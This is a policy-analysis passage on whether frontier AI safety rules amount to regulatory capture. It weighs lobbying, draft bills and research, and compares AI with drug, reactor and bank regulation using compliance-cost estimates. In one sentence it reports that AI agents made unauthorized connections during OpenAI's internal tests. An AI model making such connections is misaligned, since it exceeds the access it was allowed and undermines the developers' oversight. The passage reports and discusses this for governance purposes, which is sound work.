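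The rules for evaluators changed less than it may seem. The draft let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that the June framework also had developers hire an evaluator. But the framework barred financial ties between them and proposed a system for assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one.

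Anthropic's draft bill infuriated people who wanted stricter rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He thought it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was, and concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft turned the June ideas into legal language at the request of policymakers and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, which would mean Anthropic was prepared to settle for very little. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic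 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company said it would revise the draft.

In November, Amodei outlined a stricter law that would let the government block risky training. Axios reported that Sacks called this plan regulatory capture too. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserted, but did not really argue, that AI would turn out well if everybody did their jobs. Within about six weeks, critics had accused the same company of seeking some rules that were too weak and others that were too strong.

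### Lobbying and political spending

Federal lobbying disclosures show that OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. In 2025, each spent about $3 million. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024 and $26 million in 2025. These totals cover every subject on which a company lobbied, so only part of Meta's spending concerned AI. They also don't separate spending in support of rules from spending against them.

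Campaign money is easier to interpret because the groups that receive it state their aims. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers that included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million, less than a fifth of that amount, to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

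Firms lobbying against rules may be right that a particular law would do more harm than good. But if an industry defeats a worthwhile rule, that is also capture, of the kind Carpenter and Moss call corrosive. Investors in start-ups also have a financial reason to describe safety rules as a plot by incumbents.

### Research on capture in AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is based on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities and civil society, and none worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Most worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. As examples, they cited companies' attempts to raise the EU AI Act's compute thresholds and widen its exemption for open-source models.

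Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two were sceptical. One thought AI companies weren't trying to build regulatory barriers because they had yet to sell their products successfully. The other said such barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The first reason is now out of date, since Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026. The second still applies to the most advanced models but not to cheaper ones.

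A former congressional staff member described a more plausible strategy. A large company may want to make its existing practices law, so that it spends little to comply while its competitors have to catch up. Other interviewees thought that some companies sincerely cared about safety, or supported rules to gain a political advantage over a competitor that was behaving badly. Wei and colleagues add that companies that publicly support regulation are often much less supportive in private.

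Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They mentioned agenda-setting most often as a channel of influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews. For example, a company can set the agenda by publishing a safety policy that lawmakers then use as a model. Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews. Seventeen interviews are too few to measure how common such influence is, but they show that people close to the process were worried mainly about under-regulation.

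In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues counted 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles, mostly justified by arguments against regulation. News reports rarely show that what companies did or said changed a policy, so many of these instances would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, agrees with Wei's interviewees that technology companies have very rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, though he finds that large ones have often used existing regulation to their advantage.

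Other authors warn that incumbents will seek more regulation. Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that AI safety rules have enormous potential for capture, describes the injustices that could follow, and criticizes several proposals for preventing them. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, applies Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and incumbent developers as the bootleggers. It sees a motive in the fierce competition among developers, which has cut prices for models of a given quality by about 80% since 2023. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), expects large technology companies to shape any new AI law and would rely on long-standing general law instead. These are reasons to expect capture, but they don't show that any particular company has achieved it.

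Companies can also play governments off against each other. *AI regulation* (Lancieri et al., 2025) treats AI policy as a game in which a government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, and the government then chooses whether to enforce its rules. Companies can also leave the country, a threat that carries more weight if another government offers lighter rules. In a ProMarket summary of the paper, Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold mention that Meta and Apple delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. The three researchers fear that governments will end up with similar rules because companies have persuaded all of them to regulate lightly.

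OpenAI's request to California in 2025 was a mild version of this, since it asked the state to accept compliance with another government's rules. That can be sensible if the two sets of rules are equally strict, because it spares companies duplicate paperwork, but it lowers the standard if the other rules are weaker.

### How the charge holds up

Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture starts with a definite account of the public interest. Wei's interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so even this first step is contentious. Even if the goal is to prevent more harm from catastrophic accidents than the rules cost, nobody has yet measured whether the state laws achieve it, or whether they would have achieved it better without the companies' involvement.

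The standard also requires policy to have moved towards the industry's interests. Most of the changes on record did so by reducing the duties of large developers. California removed the power to sue before harm occurred from SB 1047, and the governor then vetoed the bill. New York cut its maximum fines by 90%. None of these changes put a new cost on small competitors, so they fit corrosive capture better than Sacks's charge. Each also had other possible causes. California's governor, for example, objected that SB 1047 focused on the largest models and overlooked dangerous uses of smaller ones.

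Plenty of evidence shows that companies tried to influence the rules, but very little reveals their intent. No internal document made public shows Anthropic saying that it wants safety rules in order to burden its competitors. The leaked draft comes closest, but its most controversial clause would have limited the government's power over every developer.

Companies' positions on AI rules only partly match the prediction that large incumbents will support regulation and smaller firms will oppose it. In 2024, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined start-up investors in opposing SB 1047, while Anthropic, then smaller than any of the three, came closer to supporting it. The broad support for a slower pace in 2026 fits the prediction better, because it came from the leading developers.

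The best evidence against the simple charge that Anthropic supports AI rules to shut out competitors is its support for a revenue threshold that exempts nearly all start-ups. In Hviid and Olczak's model, a company profits from a costly rule only if the rule drives out or keeps out a competitor. Without the threshold, Anthropic's support for rules that also bind Anthropic would be weak evidence against that charge.

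The exemptions don't protect Anthropic's large competitors, so Anthropic's influence over the design of the tests could give it an advantage over them. If the law requires the kind of evaluation that Anthropic already does, Anthropic will have less to change than they will. The advantage would be tiny if the law required only paperwork, but it could be much larger if evaluators could block a release and judged every company by methods developed at Anthropic.

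Anthropic's commercial lead also supports the charge. A company that is ahead may gain if everyone slows down, and in November Amodei wrote that a company can set an example on safety more effectively when it leads, though it can still do so to some extent from behind. But Anthropic was already asking for regulation in 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead, so its lead can't explain why it first took that position. Altman's support in September 2026 also weakens this argument, since by Karpf's account Anthropic was beating OpenAI by then.

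A slower pace might suit all the leading companies, though. Suppose two of them each spend $10 billion a year on research, mostly to keep up with each other. Either would fall behind if it cut its budget by 10% alone, but if both did, each would save $1 billion without losing ground to the other. Agreeing to do this would normally risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Companies that feared an accident would ask for that support too. The savings would be short-lived if developers outside the agreement caught up.

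Anthropic has also given evaluators access and delayed its own training without any law requiring it. A company interested only in burdening others would have no reason to do this. But Karpf points out that Anthropic can reverse voluntary steps whenever they become inconvenient. The bill it showed Congress in private was also weaker than the framework it had published.

Public statements can't establish the companies' motives, and the same person may want both to prevent a catastrophe and to protect a lead. The revised bill will be better evidence of what Anthropic is willing to accept. If the bill lets an agency act when an evaluation is missing or inadequate, it will be harder to suspect the company of wanting weak oversight. But if Anthropic asks Congress to lower the revenue threshold, or opposes a cheaper way for smaller developers to meet the same standard, Sacks's charge will be more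 convincing.

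## Where the three industries resemble AI compute and where they differ

Regulation affected competition differently in drugs, nuclear power and banking. The largest drug companies gained in innovation after 1962, while reactor builders lost most of their customers. Few new banks opened after 2008, but economists can't say how much of this regulation caused. The table compares the three industries with AI under the laws already passed. Its AI cost figure assumes that compliance costs $5 million.

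| | Drugs | Reactors | Banks | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost compared with other costs | The 1962 law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug | Up to $500 million per design, for plants that cost billions | About 9% of running costs at the smallest banks | About 1% of a $556 million project |
| What the cost applies to | Each drug | Each design and each plant | Mostly the firm | The firm, plus each model |
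| Type of rule | Approval | Approval | Approval to open, then supervision | Disclosure, with required testing in Europe |
| Exemptions | Lower fees, same evidence | Lower fees, same safety review | Strictest rules only for larger banks | Compute thresholds, and a $500 million revenue gate in US states |
| Advantage of being known to the regulator | Large | Some | Unclear | Small without approval |
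| Openings for small firms | License drugs to large firms | Few | Sell the bank | Build on other firms' models |
| Rivals outside the rules | Few | Coal and gas plants | Non-bank lenders | Smaller models, some foreign developers, downloaded models |
| Speed of review and of product change | Years of trials, for drugs sold for a decade or more | Years, for plants that run for decades | Continuous supervision | No approval yet; models change within weeks |
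| Does approval win customers' trust? | Yes | Buyers require it, but price decides | Yes, together with deposit insurance | Unproven |

### Costs and exemptions

Clinical trials account for much of the cost of bringing a drug to market. AI developers spend most of their money on chips and staff, which they need under any rules. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, therefore expects compliance to be a small fraction of development costs. This is plausible for reports and risk assessments, but waiting for permission could cost far more.

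In nuclear power, regulation can be expensive even when the licence costs little compared with the project. NuScale's $500 million licensing cost was small beside a $9.3 billion plant, but rules that change during construction can make the plant more expensive. An AI regulator could similarly raise the cost of a training run by changing the requirements partway through.

Drug companies pay for trials of each product, but AI developers might not have to pay for a review of each model. According to Ball, developers update their models almost weekly, so reviewing every version would be very expensive. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models. That could cost less overall, but companies with many models would benefit most. If a review cost $2 million per model or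 $5 million per company, a company with 20 models would save $35 million under the company-wide review, while a company with one model would pay $3 million more.

Drug and reactor regulators charge some applicants lower fees but still require evidence of safety from all of them. Banking and AI laws exempt smaller firms from whole sets of duties. Exemptions protect small firms much better than fee discounts do, because fees were only a small part of the cost of approval in both drugs and nuclear power.

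### Familiarity, partners and outside rivals

The FDA approved drugs faster for companies that had submitted many before, and the NRC reviewed NuScale's second design faster than its first. Disclosure rules give established companies little of this advantage, because companies don't have to wait for approval. But if an American agency began approving AI models, some developers would already have a record with the government. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had carried out 40 evaluations of unreleased models by May 2026 and announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen 2026).

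Small drug companies often license their discoveries to larger ones that can afford the late-stage trials. In AI, small companies more often use large companies' models, either by paying for access or by downloading an open-weight model, which anyone can copy, run and modify. Either way, they avoid the cost of training a frontier model and of complying with the rules for doing so. But they still need competition among frontier developers, since they would probably pay more with two models to choose from instead of six.

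Foreign and American drug companies both need the FDA's approval to sell in the United States. Reactor builders, by contrast, lost business to coal and gas plants that needed no NRC licence. AI is somewhere in between, because a law can cover foreign companies that sell access to their models but can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A very costly rule might therefore drive customers to models it doesn't cover instead of increasing the covered developers' profits.

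Belfield suggests extending the rules abroad by barring countries without a certified system of AI regulation from importing the most advanced chips. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers each, whereas each type of equipment under international nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

### Speed and trust

Delay matters more when a product doesn't stay on the market for long. If the FDA takes ten months to review a drug that then sells for 12 years, the review equals 7% of the drug's time on sale. For an AI model that a better one replaces after a year, a 90-day review equals 25%.

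A quick review may miss something important. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers noticed AI agents making unauthorized connections during internal tests, but the company didn't understand what this meant until an audit in July. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that developers should publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, though it warns that neither length of time shows whether a model is safe. The paper also proposes that each developer say in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step.

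Approval can recover part of its cost if it makes customers more willing to buy. Patients can't easily tell whether a drug works, so they benefit from the FDA's judgement. A business can test an AI model on its own tasks, and the catastrophes that frontier rules address would mostly harm other people. Customers may therefore pay little extra for a certified model. Those who would pay more, such as hospitals and banks, would probably value certification most for models from developers they didn't know.

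Ball proposes a different reward. Developers who choose to be certified by a private, government-authorized body would be protected from injury lawsuits when customers misuse their models. Several such bodies would compete, partly on cost, which might make certification affordable for a small developer. Competition would also give the bodies a reason to be lenient, and Ball includes safeguards against this.

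### The fixed-cost model applied to three AI rules

In Hviid and Olczak's model, a rule that raises every firm's fixed cost helps the survivors only if it removes a competitor. In the earlier example, where customers buy 13 − *p* units and each unit costs 1 to make, six firms can survive if each has a fixed cost between 2.25 and 2.94. If the cost is equally likely to start anywhere in that range, each 1% added to it has about a 4% chance of pushing one firm out. The AI industry is more complex and its developers are far from identical, but the model gives a rough idea of which rules are expensive enough to matter.

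Suppose six developers each spend $556 million a year on a project just above 10^26 FLOP. Publishing safety reports that cost $5 million would add 0.9% to each developer's spending, with about a 3% chance that one would drop out. On a $5 billion project, the chance would be well under 1%. The true effect is probably smaller, since the leading developers already publish much of this information and the state laws exempt companies below the revenue threshold from the main duties. The chance would be much higher only if reports cost many times more than $5 million or a developer was already close to giving up. The closest precedent is the disclosure that stock-market regulators require of listed companies, rather than the approval of drugs or reactors.

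Audited testing could have a larger effect. At $50 million a year, it would add 9% to the cost of the $556 million project, with about a one-in-three chance of removing a developer. It would add only 1% to the cost of a $5 billion project, with about a 4% chance of removing one. The effect therefore depends as much on the size of the smallest covered developer as on the price of the tests.

The cost of testing also depends on how the law defines a new model. Belfield expected each company to carry out a frontier training run only once or twice a year. If testing costs $2 million per model, testing two models a year costs $4 million. If 50 small updates each need the same tests, the total rises to $100 million, or 18% of the smaller project's cost, and the chance of losing a developer rises to about two in three.

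A licence adds a wait and the risk of refusal. For a start-up that spends $20 million a month, a wait of two to three months costs $40 million to $60 million, or 7% to 11% of the project. If all six developers faced a similar cost, the chance of losing one would be roughly 27% to 41%. The cost would be much lower if the agency reviewed the model while the developer was still finishing it.

Rejecting a model can cost its developer as much as delaying it. If an agency permanently rejected one finished model in ten, a developer would need to earn 11% more from each approved model to cover its costs. That percentage is the same for a $5 billion project as for a small one, so a licence could plausibly reduce the number of frontier developers even when all of them are very large. Rejections would do less harm if developers could usually fix a rejected model and resubmit it.

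The timing of the decision also affects how much a developer loses if the agency refuses a licence. A licence before training resembles a reactor's construction permit. The developer has to wait, but it has not yet spent most of the money. A licence before release resembles the NRC's older operating licence, which a company receives only after it has spent most of the construction cost. The NRC's newer combined licence lists in advance the tests that a finished plant must pass. An AI agency could do the same before training, although a model's abilities would be harder to predict than a plant's performance.

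### Growing firms and open-weight developers

A duty that costs $5 million gives a firm close to the $500 million revenue threshold little reason to stop growing. If each extra dollar of revenue yields 10 cents of profit, the firm recovers the cost once its revenue reaches $550 million. Anthropic's revenue rate grew more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026, according to figures Kahn reports. A company growing that fast would go from $500 million to $550 million in less than two weeks.

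Testing that cost $50 million a year would be a bigger obstacle, since the firm would need $1 billion in revenue before growth covered the expense. Under a licensing system, the firm would also face its first review while trying to catch up with rivals the agency had known for years. A simpler review for firms that have just crossed the threshold would help, but reducing the testing would be a poor idea if their models were as dangerous as the leaders'.

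Some open-weight developers give their models away and have no sales to pay for compliance. The revenue threshold protects them in the United States unless they belong to a large company. Europe has no such threshold, so a $5 million compliance bill could take 9% of a non-profit laboratory's $56 million project budget. The laboratory couldn't pass this cost on to customers, so it would have to raise more donations or train a smaller model.

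An open-weight developer may also be unable to comply, however much it spends. Ball notes that such developers often can't monitor how people use their models, and that users can remove the safeguards with very little computing. A licence that required continued control after release would in effect ban open weights. Amodei says he wants rules that allow open-weight models while addressing their particular risks, and adds that these models still need expensive computing to run. Banning them could still reduce competition more than losing one paid service would, because a free model limits what other developers can charge.

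### Queues, China, cars and aircraft

Sacks's warning that an AI agency would create queues applies to rules that require approval, not to rules that only require companies to publish reports. Epoch AI's projections imply about 57 new models a year above 10^26 FLOP from the start of 2027 to the start of 2030. If an agency had to approve them all but could review only 40 a year, about 50 models would be waiting after three years, and the next one would wait about 15 months. Hiring more reviewers or exempting companies below a revenue threshold could prevent this.

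A deadline could also prevent queues, but at some loss of safety. OpenAI has proposed mandatory testing by CAISI before release, with a deadline after which a developer can go ahead even if the tests aren't finished. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to finish tests on time. Even then, CAISI couldn't block a release.

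Sacks also said that an agency would handicap the United States because China would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn replied that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and identifying AI-generated content. But these rules don't require safety approval, so they don't show that Chinese developers would face similar delays. How much the United States would lose depends partly on when developers have to wait. A wait before release delays sales, but research can continue. With two training runs a year and a 90-day wait before each run, a developer could lose up to half the year's training time unless the agency reviewed its plans during the previous run.

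Kahn's examples of restaurants and cars show that regulated industries can be competitive. He also points out that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting vehicles, and he doubts that regulation is the main reason the car industry is concentrated. But Sacks's "DMV" is a poor name for what he and Kahn are discussing, because a DMV deals with drivers and individual vehicles and does not approve new designs. American carmakers certify that their own designs meet federal safety standards, and the government can order a recall if it later finds a defect. AI testing backed by a power to reverse releases would be similar, and it need not create a queue for approval. It would work badly for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

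Amodei prefers the comparison with aircraft, which need a certificate before an airline can use them. Aircraft are a harder case for Kahn than restaurants, because Boeing and Airbus make most large passenger jets. But developing a jet costs so much that few companies would do it under any rules, and the same is true of frontier AI. Aviation also shows the danger of relying too heavily on a manufacturer's own checks. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX. The regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two 737 MAX jets later crashed, killing 346 people.

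### A drug agency for AI

In spring 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models the way the FDA approves medicines. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes resistance to the idea from the technology industry and other parts of the White House. In May, Trump called off signing a much milder order, under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 90 days before release. The order he signed in June cut this period to 30 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause stating that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing.

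Görgen objects that even the May draft had little in common with the FDA. The draft would have let the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, test models in secret, whereas the FDA publishes its evaluations and companies can challenge its decisions in court. Secrecy also affects competition, because a little-known developer can't reassure customers with test results that nobody may see. It would bear the cost of testing without gaining much trust.

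Carpenter and Ezell (2024) raise more basic doubts about defining the product and its possible harms. A drug is the same compound after approval as it was in the trials, but an AI model may change a week after approval, or become more dangerous when someone connects it to new tools. A drug trial can also measure whether patients recover from a particular disease, whereas nobody has an equally clear test for whether a model will escape its developer's control.

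Amodei lists drugs among his analogies for AI, but in the same essay he complains that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. He expects AI to produce so many new drugs that they will overwhelm the system unless governments reform it. An AI agency could be overwhelmed in the same way if it had to approve every model from the beginning.

Drug approval is the closest precedent for requiring a licence before an AI model is released, because drug companies pay for both the product and the tests before they can sell anything. Medical devices suggest a cheaper way to handle updates. The maker of a moderately risky device usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. An AI developer could likewise avoid a full review of an update by showing that it added no dangerous capability.

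### The comparison with bank supervision

Bank supervision is a better precedent for company-wide audits. Supervisors monitor a bank continuously without having to approve each loan. In September, Amodei cited them as a precedent for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three things his plan leaves out: funding that doesn't come directly from the banks they supervise, measures they can escalate, and the power to halt an activity. They propose paying AI evaluators from a common fund and giving an outsider the power to stop certain training runs and releases, at first by contract and later by law.

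They point out that American bank supervision began in a similar way. Before the country had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members and expelled those that failed. This history is less reassuring for competition, because established firms could also use such powers against newcomers. An AI version would need to admit any developer that met its published conditions.

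Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, would start with a law barring companies from training a model above a certain compute threshold unless they submit to supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, interview staff and delay a release if they found a serious risk. If every developer that accepts supervision may train, this requirement is much cheaper than a licence that the agency can refuse. Wills admits that companies may not always know what supervisors want. That uncertainty is probably harder on a new firm than on one that deals with supervisors every week. Supervisors may also become too deferential to companies that could hire them at much higher pay.

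The NRC's resident inspectors are another model for close supervision. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that having officials in the building matters less than giving them constant access to information and enough time to get to know each company. Such supervision requires many staff per company, so its cost would be largely fixed. If developers paid equal shares, the smallest would bear the greatest burden relative to their size.

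Mehta (2026) borrows from the capital rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which require riskier banks to hold more capital. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, developers would score each model they use internally by multiplying its effective training compute by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously it can act and one for how many systems and users it could affect. A higher score would mean more testing, more audits and tighter limits on use. If two equally autonomous models each took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but one could affect 50 times as many systems and users, that model's score would be 50 times as high, even though both are on the same side of any compute threshold. If the cost of the safeguards rose with the score, the developer of the less widely used model would pay much less, which is the opposite of what happens with a $5 million filing.
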